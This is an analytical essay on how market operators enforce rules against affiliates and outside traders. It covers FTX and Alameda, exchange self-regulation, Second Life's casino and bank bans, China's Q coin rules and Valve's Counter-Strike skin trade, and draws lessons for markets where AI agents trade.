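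### An operator that exempted its own trader

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange based in the Bahamas. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm that was one of its customers. Like many such exchanges, FTX let customers borrow to make larger bets and closed their positions automatically if they lost too much.

Suppose a trader deposits $1m and takes a $5m position. If the price falls by 15%, the trader has lost $750,000, and the exchange sells the position. The remaining $250,000 belongs to the trader. If the exchange didn't force the sale, the trader could wait in the hope of a recovery. If the fall reached 40%, the loss would be $2m, twice the deposit, and the exchange would have to find the other $1m. If it can't spare the capital, the money comes from other customers.

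Alameda was exempt from this rule. At Bankman-Fried's trial, FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that the exchange's software also let Alameda withdraw more money than it had in its account. Alameda used billions of dollars of customers' money, and FTX collapsed in November 2022 when customers tried to withdraw their deposits. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, finding that customers had lost $8bn.

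FTX enforced its liquidation rule against ordinary customers, but in terms of the model above, it had little to gain from enforcing the rule against Alameda, because the same man controlled both companies and other people bore most of the losses. So an operator's record of penalizing strangers is weak evidence of how it treats its affiliates. An AI company that runs an agent market and has its own agents trading there would face the same temptation, and an exemption in its software would be just as hard for outsiders to see.

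American securities law treats this kind of affiliation as a danger even when no one has done anything wrong. In 2001 the Pacific Exchange wanted to move its share trading to an electronic market called ArcaEx, which owned a broker named Wave Securities. The SEC worried that Wave might get faster trades or better information than other brokers. It allowed the plan on condition that the Pacific Exchange would not have the main responsibility for examining Wave. The exchange also had to file the rules and fees for Wave's order-routing service with the SEC, and Wave could not use that service to discriminate unfairly between customers.

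Under those conditions, a private exemption like Alameda's would have broken the rules from the start, even if no customer had lost money. But an operator willing to lie to its customers may also lie in its filings. FTX collapsed even though its Bahamian subsidiary was registered with the local securities regulator. A licence lets a supervisor inspect the operator's books and software, but this helps only if the supervisor actually inspects them.

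### What separation can fix

The most common remedy is to move regulation into a separate subsidiary with its own board, as the NASD did in 1996. This makes it harder for the people who sell the exchange's services to see confidential information about its members or to interfere in a case. The New York Stock Exchange at first relied on weaker safeguards, such as requiring its regulatory staff to promise in writing not to share this information with the staff who ran the market.

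A subsidiary still depends on its parent for money. Selling the market, as the NASD did with Nasdaq, doesn't entirely solve this. One electronic trading network pointed out to GAO that Nasdaq would remain the biggest customer of the NASD's regulatory arm, which would therefore have a financial reason to please it.

The same problem affects an exchange that hires an outside contractor to monitor its trading. The contractor doesn't share directly in the exchange's profits and may be able to see trading on several markets. But an exchange that wants weak enforcement can buy a cheap service, or not renew the contract after an unwelcome investigation. SEC officials told GAO that an exchange remained legally responsible for regulatory work it contracted out. This rule seems essential for agent markets, because without it an operator could pay a contractor to fail and then blame the contractor.

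Ring-fencing the budget, so that the operator can't spend regulatory money on anything else, deals with the SEC's concern about the misuse of fees but doesn't ensure that there is enough money. If a platform collects $5m in regulatory fees and proper surveillance costs $8m, a ring-fenced budget is still $3m short. Tying the budget to trading volume isn't a good solution, because the budget would fall when trade moved to a rival, while the work of following trades between the two markets might increase. A public supervisor could set a minimum budget, but it would need to know what good surveillance costs.

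In November 2004 the SEC proposed a broader set of reforms. Exchanges would need a majority of independent directors on their boards, and only independent directors could sit on the committees for pay, audit and regulation. Exchanges would also have to separate regulation from their commercial work, publish information about their finances and regulatory programmes, and send the SEC quarterly and annual reports on their examinations and investigations. Fleckner reported in 2006 that the SEC had so far been slow to enact the proposals, and he thought the caution was wise.

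Audits and reports can miss misconduct if they examine an exchange's procedures rather than its trades. By 2002 the SEC was already inspecting exchanges' surveillance and disciplinary programmes, but specialists were still cheating their customers. Interpositioning leaves a distinctive pattern in trading records, in which a specialist's account buys from one customer and moments later sells the same number of shares to another at a higher price. A program could search an agent market's records for similar patterns if someone other than the operator had a complete copy.

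Fleckner proposed going beyond a separate subsidiary by having the exchange's regulatory staff report to the SEC instead of the exchange's board. He also wanted an exchange that listed its own shares to list them on a second exchange, so that it wouldn't be the only judge of whether it met its own listing standards. Changing who the staff report to deals with the conflict most directly, because the operator could no longer fire an investigator for annoying a large customer. Investigators could still work inside the company and see its data as trades happened. But their independence would depend on whether the public body above them had the authority to protect them and enough staff to read their reports.

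## Two virtual currencies: Linden dollars policed by a company, Q coins by the Chinese state

Unlike stock exchanges, most companies that issued virtual currencies in the 2000s did not operate under laws written for them. The San Francisco company Linden Lab policed the Linden dollar, the currency of its virtual world Second Life, through its terms of service. In China, the central bank and several ministries set limits on the Q coin, which the internet company Tencent sold to users of its messaging service. Linden Lab let users exchange its currency for cash and then had to deal with the casinos and banks that this attracted. Tencent offered no way to exchange Q coins for cash, but users found ways to do it.

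### Buying and selling Linden dollars

Second Life's users control animated figures called avatars and use Linden dollars to buy and sell the virtual clothes, houses and land they make. Users could buy Linden dollars from each other with US dollars on the LindeX, an exchange run by Linden Lab. In late 2007 one US dollar bought about 270 Linden dollars.

Outside websites traded Linden dollars before Linden Lab opened its own exchange, the LindeX. Those sites were handling more than $300,000 a month when it opened, according to a statement by the company's founder, Philip Rosedale, in Finextra's *Linden Lab launches virtual currency exchange*. The company's finance chief, John Zdanowski, said in CNNMoney's *How real money works in Second Life* (2006) that putting the trade in one place would make the price steadier. He thought the exchange probably brought in less than 10% of the company's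 revenue.

A fee schedule in makefreelinden's *Second Life* (2008) lists charges of 30 cents per purchase on the LindeX and 3.5% per sale. The company therefore earned $3.80 when one user sold another $100 worth of Linden dollars there, but nothing when they traded on an outside website. Land mattered more to the business than currency fees. Rosedale told MIT Technology Review that landowners paid a monthly fee starting at $9.95, and that the company stopped taxing transactions after a users' revolt in 2003.

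This gave Linden Lab good reason to tolerate the outside exchanges. The company lost a few dollars in fees on every $100 they handled, but people who expected to turn Linden dollars into cash were more likely to rent land and open a business on it. In terms of the model above, the fee was small and convertibility probably raised demand a lot.

MIT Technology Review (2007) pointed out in August 2007 that Linden Lab encouraged people to treat Linden dollars as real money, but that its terms of service called the currency a "limited license right" that the company would not redeem. The company therefore benefited from people being able to exchange Linden dollars for real money without promising that they always could.

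### The gambling ban

By 2007 Second Life had hundreds of casinos. Linden Lab said it had received no clear official guidance on whether they were legal, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The company invited the FBI to look around. Engadget's *The Virtual Whirl* (2010) reports that the investigators raised no concerns, and rejects the common belief that the FBI prompted the gambling ban that followed. At about this time, one casino owner asked Linden Lab whether he could stay in business. He told InformationWeek (*Second Life Casino Owner Left Scrambling After Gambling Ban*) that the company refused to let him advertise in its public channels and left him and his customers to judge whether they were breaking the law.

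On 25 July 2007 Linden Lab banned betting on games of chance and real sporting events (AFP, 2007). The ban took effect immediately, and casino owners got no compensation. The company's *Policy Regarding Wagering in Second Life* allowed staff to delete gambling machines, close accounts without a refund, and report users to the authorities and financial institutions.

The ban depended on whether winnings could leave the virtual economy as real money. A slot machine that paid out in Linden dollars was forbidden, but one that paid out in novelty objects would probably be allowed if players couldn't readily turn those objects into money.

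Gambling had made up about 5% of Second Life's economy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007), so Linden Lab gave up some business, though not entirely by choice. It said it had to comply with American gambling law and the credit card associations' rules. Congress had passed a new law against internet gambling the previous autumn, and the company would have struggled to sell anything if the card networks had cut it off. These pressures raised the share of the harm that it could expect to pay for.

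Linden Lab also banned more than it had to. Because gambling laws differ between countries, it applied a single rule to everyone, including users in places where online gambling was legal. An operator that can't find out what the law requires, and would suffer badly from a mistake, will tend to restrict its market more than necessary.

### The collapse of Ginko Financial

Ginko Financial was a "bank" inside Second Life where avatars could deposit Linden dollars at cash machines and collect interest. According to MediaVillage's *Second Life Bank Collapse*, it offered 0.19% a day in its first year (about 100% a year, compounded) and later 0.10% a day (about 44% a year). An avatar called Nicholas Portocarrero ran it and refused to discuss its investments.

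On 27 July 2007, two days after the gambling ban, Ginko suspended withdrawals. It then cut the daily limit from 300,000 Linden dollars to 5,000, or about $19. Portocarrero told Virtually Blind (2007), a blog on the law of virtual worlds, that the ban had caused a panic. He had an obvious reason to blame someone else, but the timing makes a connection plausible.

Ginko was fragile in any case. It claimed deposits of 192 million Linden dollars, but Portocarrero had said that it kept only about 5% of deposits available for withdrawals. Five months before the run, Virtually Blind's *Law Journal Says Ginko Financial Probable Ponzi* (2007) had reported a warning that Ginko was probably a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier depositors with money from later ones.

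Ginko then turned its customers' deposits into "perpetual bonds". Customers could sell these only on a Second Life stock exchange that Ginko's former head partly owned, and he earned a fee on every trade. The bonds soon sold for pennies on the dollar, and by October they no longer existed.

The usual estimate of the loss, about $750,000, comes from converting Ginko's own deposit figure into US dollars. At 270 Linden dollars to the US dollar, the deposits would be worth about $711,000, which may explain why some reports give $700,000. Neither figure is reliable, because customers' balances may have included interest that Ginko had credited but never earned, and because Ginko claimed on the evening of the run that its deposits were rising.

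Reports also disagree about the number of victims. MediaVillage says the collapse affected at least 18,000 users, while MIT Technology Review's *The Fleecing of the Avatars* (2007) says Ginko persuaded hundreds of people to deposit money. If there were 18,000 depositors, the average loss was only about $42, too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Even a retired navy technician who lost $460 told the magazine he would join a group lawsuit but wouldn't sue alone.

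By December no government had acted on the losses, according to Benjamin Duranske, the lawyer who wrote Virtually Blind. Linden Lab denied responsibility, and one of its executives advised users to make sure they could trust the people they dealt with. But the company issued the currency and said it monitored every transaction, so it was better placed than any customer to investigate a bank that had already attracted public suspicion.

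The reputation argument should apply well in a case like this, because the victims were Linden Lab's own customers and could leave. Concern for its reputation did eventually lead the company to act, but only after the money was gone.

### A government licence as the test

In January 2008 Linden Lab announced that from the 22nd nobody could offer interest or a direct return on investments in Second Life without "an applicable government registration statement or financial institution charter." Users had about two weeks to prepare. The announcement, reproduced in Creative Shed's *Virtual banking* (2008), mentions complaints about banks that had broken their promises. Some of these banks had advertised annual returns of 20%, 40% or 60%.

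Linden Lab said in its *Policy regarding inworld banks* that it "can't and won't become a virtual banking regulator", because regulating banks was complicated and a job for governments. It would delete the cash machines of anyone who kept running a bank without a licence, and could suspend their accounts or take their land. Linden Lab thus let a public authority decide who was trustworthy and used its control over its servers to exclude everyone else.

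This took little money or effort to apply. But *No More Banking!* (Llewelyn, 2008) called it a complete ban in practice, because a virtual bank had almost no chance of getting a charter in any country. Linden Lab acknowledged that it knew of no chartered bank doing banking business in Second Life. It also insisted in its contract that it would not honour any cash value for its currency, so a regulator might well have hesitated to license deposits in it.

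The test had a second weakness. According to the legal site FindLaw, a licence from a foreign country would apparently count too. If so, the test was only as strict as the most lenient regulator whose documents Linden Lab accepted. An agent market that copied this policy might shut out every service that regulators didn't yet know how to license, and it would have to decide which foreign licences to trust.

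The ban also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. Linden Lab closed about a dozen banks, according to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*. Some had paid interest as promised, while others had gambled with deposits or lost them in virtual land deals. ABA Journal's *Second Life Lesson* reports that players couldn't withdraw their money after the shutdown. A public bank supervisor can often transfer deposits to another bank or pay depositors from an insurance fund. Linden Lab could do neither, but it could have given the banks longer to repay their customers.

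### Marc Bragg's frozen account

Some users worried as much about the company's enforcement powers as about the banks. In April 2006 Marc Bragg, a lawyer in Pennsylvania, bought a piece of virtual land called Taessot for $300. Linden Lab accused him of manipulating an auction to get it cheaply, took the land back and froze his account, which also held his other land, his goods and his Linden dollars. Bragg sued, which few users could have managed, over the loss of property that MIT Technology Review valued at about $8,000.

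In *Bragg v. Linden Research* (2007), Linden Lab wanted the case to go to private arbitration, as its terms required. Judge Eduardo Robreno refused because he found the arbitration clause too one-sided to enforce. The company could close an account "for any reason or no reason", keep a user's money on mere suspicion of fraud, and change the contract whenever it liked. A user who objected had to start a confidential arbitration in San Francisco before three arbitrators.

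Robreno estimated that arbitrating a claim of $75,000, the smallest that a federal court would hear in this kind of case, would cost $17,250, made up of $2,625 in administrative costs and $4,875 for each of three arbitrators. Bragg would have had to advance about half, more than the reported value of everything he had lost. Linden Lab put the total at $7,500, which Robreno also thought was too much. The company then offered to pay the initial fees, accept fewer arbitrators and hold the arbitration in Philadelphia, but Robreno declined to rewrite the contract for it.

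He also considered whether Bragg could have gone elsewhere. Other virtual worlds existed, but only Second Life granted users property rights in virtual land, and Rosedale had promoted it by promising, "What you have in Second Life is real and it is yours." Being free to leave gives a user little protection if he must abandon his property. The same would be true for an owner whose agents had built up credits and customers on one platform.

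Robreno decided only that Bragg could sue Rosedale in Pennsylvania and that the company couldn't force him into arbitration. He didn't decide who owned the virtual land or whether Bragg had cheated. The parties later settled, and Bragg got back his account and some of his belongings. So Bragg could challenge the operator in court, but the case left other users without a ruling on what an operator could confiscate.

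### FinCEN and the outside exchanges

In March 2013, FinCEN (2013), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, explained how its existing rules applied to virtual currencies. The guidance divides people into users, who obtain virtual currency to buy goods or services, exchangers, who trade it for real money as a business, and administrators, who issue it and can withdraw it from circulation. Users have no new duties. Exchangers and administrators generally count as money services businesses, so they have to register, keep records and run an anti-money-laundering programme. Linden Lab seemed to be both an administrator and an exchanger, because it issued Linden dollars and ran an exchange.

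Hypergrid Business, a site about virtual worlds, slightly overstated the case when it wrote that only the company's terms of service had governed Linden dollars before FinCEN's guidance. Linden Lab had warned in its banking policy that banking or securities laws might apply. But nobody had tested whether those laws covered the Ginko losses, whereas the guidance made it fairly clear which rules applied to companies.

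Since 2010, however, the company's terms had described the Linden dollar as a "virtual token" that gave permission to use features of Second Life, as Modem World's *The Linden Dollar* (2013) reports. In May 2013, less than two months after the guidance, the company changed its terms again to state that it did not authorise outside exchanges or any purchase or sale of Linden dollars on them. Modem World's *Lab updates SL's Terms of Service* (2013) quotes the new wording.

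Nobody outside the company knows whether FinCEN caused the change. Modem World's *ToS changes, FinCEN and speculation* (2013) suggests Linden Lab may have wanted to strengthen its claim that the currency was only a gaming token, but also lists fraud as a possible reason. It adds that keeping all trade on the LindeX wouldn't have exempted the company from FinCEN's rules.

Whatever the reason, the change also benefited the company commercially. The outside exchanges had paid it nothing, and users who followed the new terms had to use the LindeX. The company could now raise its fees with less risk of losing trade. Linden Lab (2016) replaced a flat $1 charge for cash payouts with a 1.5% fee, with a minimum of $3. It said that each payout cost more than $1 to process and that it had invested heavily in its systems. In a later notice, it raised the fee for buying currency from 40 to 60 cents, and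 attributed this partly to the cost of complying with the law and preventing money laundering.

In March 2023 the company raised the fee for buying to 10% and the fee for selling to 5%, a much larger increase that compliance doesn't explain. The company said it needed the money to offset a cut in land prices, according to Modem World's *LL announce fee changes for Second Life land and Lindex* (2023). It now earned $15 on a $100 trade, compared with $3.80 in 2008. So the company tightened its boundary once a public body took an interest, but it also made the remaining exit an important source of income.

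### How Q coins left Tencent's services

Tencent created the Q coin in 2002 and sold it for one yuan, then about 13 US cents. The company's messaging service was free, so it made money from small extras. A pair of virtual trainers for a user's avatar might cost a few coins, and a full outfit with a sports car more than a hundred (Koo, 2006). Tencent also gave coins to successful players of its games.

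In 2006 other gaming websites began accepting Q coins. Credit cards were still uncommon in China, and the coins were a convenient way to make small payments online. Fowler and Qin (2007) report in the Wall Street Journal article *QQ* that people then started using the coins to buy CDs, make-up and private chats, and that dozens of websites helped users resell them for cash.

A small trader might advertise coins at 0.8 yuan each, take payment by debit card and transfer the coins to the buyer's account. Some traders instead gave the buyer the password to an account that already held the coins. Tencent could see a transfer between accounts, but a login with a shared password would look much like an ordinary one.

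Gamblers used this market to get around China's ban on gambling. Suppose a player buys 1,000 coins from Tencent for 1,000 yuan and wins another 500 at online mahjong. If he sells all 1,500 at 0.8 yuan each, he receives 1,200 yuan, a profit of 200. He accepts the 20% discount because there is no official way to exchange coins for yuan. Second Life had an official exchange, where users paid only a few per cent to cash out.

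Outside uses of Q coins both helped and hurt Tencent's income. A shop that accepted the coins gave people another reason to buy them from Tencent. But a trader who sold them at 0.8 yuan undercut Tencent's price, and stolen coins cost it money. Tencent sued Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, for allowing users to sell the coins there. In February 2007 it also joined four other internet companies in asking the government to regulate the trade, so it was at least partly willing to have the state impose rules.

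### The Chinese rules of 2007 and 2009

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, tightly controlled the yuan and didn't want a private company's tokens to become a parallel currency or a way to launder money. An economist at Citibank told Fowler and Qin that issuing too many coins could in theory increase the money supply and cause inflation. Few people thought this likely, but outsiders couldn't rule it out because Tencent wouldn't disclose how many coins were in circulation. Tencent answered that the coins were an ordinary commodity and that nobody could officially change them back into money, according to Shacknews' *Virtual Currency Threatens Chinese Economy*.

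In February 2007 the central bank and a group of ministries issued a joint notice demanding "strict differentiation between virtual exchanges and online commerce in material products", according to the Financial Times translation quoted in emoolaw's *China Bars Conversion of Virtual Currency into Material Products* (2007). They told websites not to accept game credits for real goods and barred users from trading the credits for real money, according to the Mail & Guardian. Unlike a change to Tencent's terms, the notice also applied to shops and websites that had no contract with Tencent.

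The authorities still needed Tencent to enforce much of this. Tencent reduced the number of coins one user could send to another and closed the service that let players exchange game winnings for coins. Trade continued, and a trader told Fowler and Qin that the restrictions had made coins scarcer and that their resale price had risen by 70% in a few weeks. If the price had reached 0.8 yuan by then, it must have started at about 0.47 yuan.

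This price rise suggests that the restrictions made coins harder to transfer but left outside demand fairly strong, since the price would probably have fallen if most outside buyers had given up. Anyone who could still move coins also had more to gain from doing so. A gambler with 1,000 coins could now get 800 yuan for them instead of 470. This gain was limited because few people would pay a trader more than the one yuan per coin that Tencent charged.

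In June 2009 the ministries of culture and commerce went further and barred companies from letting users spend a virtual currency on anything except the issuer's own virtual goods and services, according to the circular quoted in Finextra's *China bans use of virtual cash for trade in the wider economy*. Barboza (2009) reported that officials wanted to prevent gambling and protect the yuan. They also wanted to protect users. The game designer Koster, in *More on China and virtual currency*, lists a right to a refund of unused currency if a service closed, a ban on sales to minors, and a three-month deadline for companies already in the business to register. Tencent said it "resolutely" supported the new rule, according to Boing Boing's *Gold farming, real money trades banned in China* (2009).

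The second rule is some evidence that the first hadn't stopped the trade. Finextra cites an estimate that China's trade in virtual money exceeded several billion yuan in 2008, after growing by about 20% a year, but that figure isn't limited to illegal sales or to Q coins. Shacknews repeats a claim that the resale price was still rising in March 2008, but it comes from unnamed sources who also alleged a news blackout. The evidence that trade continued is good for the first weeks after the 2007 notice and weak after that, and none of it measures the effect of the 2009 rule.

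### How the two enforcers compare

Linden Lab could act much faster than a government once it decided to. It closed the casinos in a day and the banks in about two weeks. But it didn't decide to close the banks until 11 months after the public warning about Ginko. Chinese officials issued their first notice within about a year of other websites starting to accept Q coins, which is quick for a public body. Unlike the FCA with cryptoassets, they didn't have to wait for a legislature.

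Linden Lab could delete any cash machine in Second Life, but it could not force Ginko's owner to repay anyone. The Chinese state could punish people, and in March 2007 a court sentenced a former executive of the gaming company Shanda to five years in prison for creating virtual items without permission and selling them, with two accomplices, for $260,000. He planned to appeal, arguing that no Chinese law covered virtual assets. A public enforcer with this much power can act before the rules are clear, which helps it stop thieves but also puts honest new businesses at risk.

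Both enforcers harmed innocent users. Casino owners lost their businesses without compensation, and customers of banks that had paid as promised lost access to their savings. Chinese players could no longer send each other as many coins or exchange their game winnings for more. The 2009 refund rule protected them if a company closed its service, while Linden Lab's terms let it keep a user's balance on suspicion alone. But a right to a refund doesn't help someone whose transfer the company has wrongly blocked. Bragg could take that kind of complaint to an independent judge, but only because he had the skill and money to challenge the contract first.

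Linden Lab failed to act on a fraud that took place openly on its own platform, probably because stopping it early would have meant investigating businesses that users liked. The Chinese authorities' rules covered virtual currency, but China Daily reported that equipment used inside a game didn't count as currency, so its sale might remain legal. A player who couldn't sell Q coins for yuan might therefore spend them on a magic sword and sell the sword instead.

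## Valve and the trade in game items outside Steam

Players can move value out of a game's market through items as easily as through currency. One of the largest trades in such items is in skins, decorative finishes for weapons in the shooting game Counter-Strike. Valve, the American company that makes the game, also runs Steam, an online games shop where players buy and sell skins. Valve's terms forbid players to sell skins for cash or gamble with them, but outside websites have long let them do both. Valve's income probably depends partly on skins being worth money, which gives it a reason to allow some trade outside Steam.

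### How a key turns into money

Players get skins by opening cases, virtual boxes with random contents. Each case needs a key, which Valve sells for $2.49. According to Mondaq's *New York Targets Valve's Loot Boxes As Illegal Gambling*, a law-firm analysis of a recent lawsuit, nearly everyone gets a common item worth pennies, and one type of case has about a 0.26% chance of containing the rarest kind of item. A player would need about 385 keys on average to get one, costing about $958. A player who used 100 keys would have a 77% chance of getting none.

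Skins don't help players win, but community trackers cited in *CSTrader* (2026), a paper that uses the skin market to test AI trading programs, valued all tradable skins at about $4–5bn in late 2025. The paper also cites a report that Valve earns over $1bn a year from keys and market fees. Both figures are rough outside estimates, and the first is based on current prices, which would fall if many owners sold at once.

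The official place to sell a skin is the Steam Community Market. Valve takes 15% of each sale there, according to FinalBoss' *NY’s AG is suing Valve over Counter‑Strike loot boxes*, which covers the same lawsuit. The seller receives the rest as Steam wallet credit and can spend it on games, hardware or more keys, but cannot withdraw it as cash.

Outside websites use two ordinary Steam features to let players sell skins for cash. The player signs in through OpenID, which lets a website confirm who owns a Steam account. He then transfers the skin to one of the site's own Steam accounts, which a bot operates, and the site pays him or finds him a buyer. Valve's servers record the transfer but not the payment.

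Gambling sites accept skins as stakes. *Behavior analysis of virtual item gambling* (2018) describes the game jackpot, which made up about half of the skin gambling market at the time. Players buy lottery tickets with skins, and the owner of the one winning ticket takes all the skins.

Suppose each outside site keeps 5%, a figure invented for this example. If ten players each stake a $100 skin in the jackpot, the winner gets skins worth $950.

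| Route | Valve receives | Outside site receives | Player receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam's market | $15 | Nothing | $85 in wallet credit |
| Outside cash market | Nothing | $5 | $95 in cash |
| Jackpot | Nothing | $5 per player | Skins worth $95 on average |

With these fees, a seller does better outside Steam at any price above about $89.50, even if he values wallet credit as highly as cash. A buyer who would have paid $100 on Steam does better at any price below $100. Between those two prices, both have a reason to trade outside Steam, and Valve loses its $15 if they do.

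But six keys bring in almost the same amount, $14.94. If the prospect of cash leads players to buy more than about six extra keys for every $100 of outside trade, Valve earns more with that trade than without it, unless it has to pay for much of the harm. The estimates of Valve's total income don't show how many keys people would buy if they could never sell what they won.

Some value also leaves Steam through the official market. PC Gamer reports that investigators for New York's attorney general sold a knife skin there and ended up with hardware that they resold for $180. The magazine points out that a thief with a stolen credit card could launder money the same way.

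### The crackdown of 2016

Valve's home-state regulator, the Washington State Gambling Commission, first asked Valve about skin gambling in February 2016. In June, Fortune (2016) cited a Bloomberg estimate that players were gambling skins worth as much as $2.3bn. A representative of one gambling site had told Bloomberg that Valve employees had been in direct contact with the site and had offered technical support. This is weak evidence that Valve wanted the gambling to continue, because the site had an interest in seeming to have Valve's approval and the support may have been routine.

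Valve acted in public only after a scandal. Two YouTubers had promoted a gambling site, CSGO Lotto, to their viewers without disclosing that they owned it. On 13 July, Erik Johnson of Valve published a statement denying any business relationship with such sites, according to *Valve Strikes Back* (2016), from the law firm Goodwin's newsletter. PC Gamer's *State regulator orders Valve to halt CS:GO skin gambling through Steam* reports that Valve then sent cease-and-desist letters to more than 20 sites, and that the total had passed 40 by October. The gambling industry publication GGB News put the number of skin gambling sites at 100 or more, so over half may never have received a letter.

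In the letters, Valve threatened to delete the sites' Steam accounts, and some sites closed, according to PCGamesN (2016). CSGO Lounge, which had handled about $1bn in bets since January, closed in August. Valve had more power over these sites than the Chicago Board of Trade had over the bucket shops. A bucket shop could get prices without signing the Board's contract, but a skin gambling site couldn't receive skins without Steam accounts, which came with Valve's terms. If Valve locked those accounts, the site also lost access to the skins in them.

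### Washington's demand and Valve's refusal

The Washington regulator was not satisfied, and on 5 October 2016 it demanded that Valve take "whatever actions are necessary" to stop sites from using Steam for gambling. It gave Valve nine days to explain how it was complying with state law, and threatened civil or criminal action.

Valve's lawyer, Liam Lavery, replied on 17 October that Valve neither ran nor promoted gambling. He asked the regulator to name any law Valve was breaking. He argued that item trading and OpenID were lawful services that benefited ordinary customers, and that Google and Facebook used OpenID too. MCV, a games trade publication, quotes him as saying that Valve did not want to turn these services off. He also wrote that the gambling sites, which Valve believed were outside the United States, could open and close without Valve's knowledge.

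Some of Lavery's argument is convincing. A state regulator would have had trouble punishing a foreign website, so it turned to the one company that could block the skins, and it didn't say how Valve should do that without hurting other users. But Lavery defended item trading as a whole, as if the only alternative were to switch it off. Valve could also have slowed trades or limited what a suspicious account could do. It later introduced restrictions that slowed trades, so it still had practical options in 2016.

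Private lawsuits didn't force Valve to change either. On the day of the regulator's demand, a federal court dismissed a class action over skin gambling. In 2022 Valve won the last of the suits from that period, according to PC Gamer's *New York sues Valve for 'letting children and adults illegally gamble'*. Players could still connect their Steam accounts to outside markets and sell skins for cash in 2026, as the news site Esports Radar explains.

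### Delayed trades and locked accounts

In a public statement, Valve (2026) lists its measures against gambling and theft. One is a cooldown, which makes players wait before trading away an item they have just received. Suppose a gambling site uses the same $100 skin to pay out ten bets a day, or 70 a week. With a one-week cooldown, the skin can pay out only one bet a week, so the site needs about 70 times as many skins. It needs far fewer if it lets customers bet with balances on its own website and moves skins only when they join or leave. The cooldown also makes honest traders wait.

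Another measure lets users reverse trades, which helps victims of theft. It should also make outside sales riskier, because a dishonest seller could take the cash and then reverse the trade. An outside market might respond by holding the seller's money until the trade can no longer be reversed.

Valve also says it has locked more than a million Steam accounts that outsiders were misusing for gambling, fraud or theft. PC Gamer's *Valve comes out swinging against New York lawsuit with rare public statement* asks whether the total includes hacked accounts and ordinary trading scams, and notes that Valve doesn't say how long the locking took. The total could mean that Valve shut out the gambling sites, or that the sites replaced their bots as fast as Valve locked them.

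Valve bars gambling businesses from sponsoring or taking part in tournaments for its games. In the months before New York sued it, Valve also introduced a rule against promoting skin gambling, case-opening and skin-trading websites, according to Esports Radar. The fact that the rule covers trading sites is some evidence that Valve doesn't welcome them. These sites compete with Steam's market for commission, so Valve also had a commercial reason to deny them publicity.

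### What a written ban is worth in court

American gambling laws generally require payment, chance and a prize, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York and Washington Take On the Final Boss of Loot Boxes*. Lawyers in the games industry argue that a random item is not a prize if the player can't sell or transfer it. Courts haven't settled this question, but several have given weight to what the company's terms allow.

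In *Mai v. Supercell*, players sued the Finnish maker of Clash Royale over its loot boxes, which are random boxes like Valve's cases. A federal court in California dismissed the case in 2023. Supercell's terms banned the sale of its items, and the court held that a grey market didn't make them things of value under the state's gambling law. According to Mondaq, courts had reached similar results under Maryland and Illinois law. In 2018, however, a federal appeals court held that a virtual casino's chips did have value under Washington law because they let players keep playing.

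A company can benefit from banning the sale of its game items on outside websites whether or not it stops those sales. Suppose two companies' items both sell for $100 on such sites. One company bans the sales in its terms of service but rarely enforces the ban, while the other openly permits them. The first may have the better legal defence, although players can make just as much money from its items. A ban is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to stop outside sales.

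### New York's lawsuit

Letitia James, New York's attorney general, sued Valve on 25 February 2026, about three years after her office first contacted the company. The difference between Valve and the outside casinos had complicated the earlier suits. James argues that Valve's own system is illegal gambling, because players pay for a random item and can then sell it. Her case therefore doesn't depend on controlling any foreign website.

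The outside markets still matter to the case because they help show that the items are worth money. CBS News' *New York AG Letitia James sues video game giant Valve* reports James's claim that one skin sold for more than $1m in 2024. According to Mondaq, the complaint also alleges that Valve knowingly tolerated outside cash markets and sometimes supported them, while saying publicly that such sales broke its terms.

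Reuters' *New York sues video game developer Valve* (2026) reports that James wants repayment for players and fines of three times Valve's alleged illegal gains. If a fine of that size were the only cost, a company would expect to profit from the gambling unless it thought its chance of paying was more than one in three. The suit also concerns New York customers, who bought keys worth tens of millions of dollars, a small part of the $1bn a year that Valve reportedly earns worldwide. An order to change how Steam works could cost Valve much more than the fine.

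Valve replies that its cases are like packs of baseball or Pokémon cards, which people have long opened, traded and resold. It says the contents are purely decorative and most players never open a case. It denies cooperating with gambling sites. It also says James wanted it to make the items non-transferable, and that it refuses to take away a right that benefits its customers.

Valve also objects on privacy grounds. It says New York wanted it to collect more information about every user worldwide, in case someone in the state was hiding their location, and to do more to check ages. Valve adds that it would obey a new law on loot boxes, but that New York's legislature has considered the issue several times without passing one. That is a fair objection to letting a prosecutor design the rules for a new kind of market, but it depends on existing gambling law not already covering loot boxes,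 which the court has to decide.

The comparison with baseball cards may help Valve less than it expects. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, courts dismissed lawsuits over card packs because the buyers had received what they paid for, without deciding whether the packs were gambling. Mondaq's *Loot Box Litigation Intensifies As Valve Fights Gambling Claims* reports that in a separate Washington class action, filed in March 2026, Valve argues that its items are not things of value because nobody can redeem them directly for cash and their value stays within its own system. The more closely skins resemble baseball cards, which people can sell for cash, the harder that argument is to maintain.

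On 18 May Valve asked Justice Nancy Bannon to dismiss the New York case permanently, according to PCGamesN's *Valve moves to dismiss gambling lawsuit against Counter-Strike 2 cases*. She appears not to have ruled on the request by early October 2026.

Making skins non-transferable would work, since players could no longer send them to a bot. *Epic, Steam, and the role of skin-betting in game (platform) economies* (2021) contrasts Steam's open trade with the approach of Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, which keeps its skins inside its game. But Valve's customers now own skins worth billions of dollars, and most of that value would probably disappear if they could no longer sell them. If Valve had banned transfers before it sold the first key, nobody would have lost anything. The operator of an agent market faces the same choice about its credits, and a ban will do much less harm if it is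 made before the market opens.

### Did Valve tolerate the leak?

Valve may have tolerated the outside markets because players buy more keys when skins are worth cash, or because it lacked a practical way to stop outsiders without harming ordinary traders.

The sites' accounts are hard to detect. A one-sided trade may be a gift to a friend, and as *CSTrader* explains, two copies of the same skin can differ in appearance and price, so a trade that looks uneven may be fair. Suppose 10 million accounts trade skins and 1,000 of them are bots run by gambling sites. A program that catches 95% of the bots and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000 would flag 950 bots and about 10,000 honest players. Valve could have staff check the busiest accounts first, but the sites could spread their trades over more bots.

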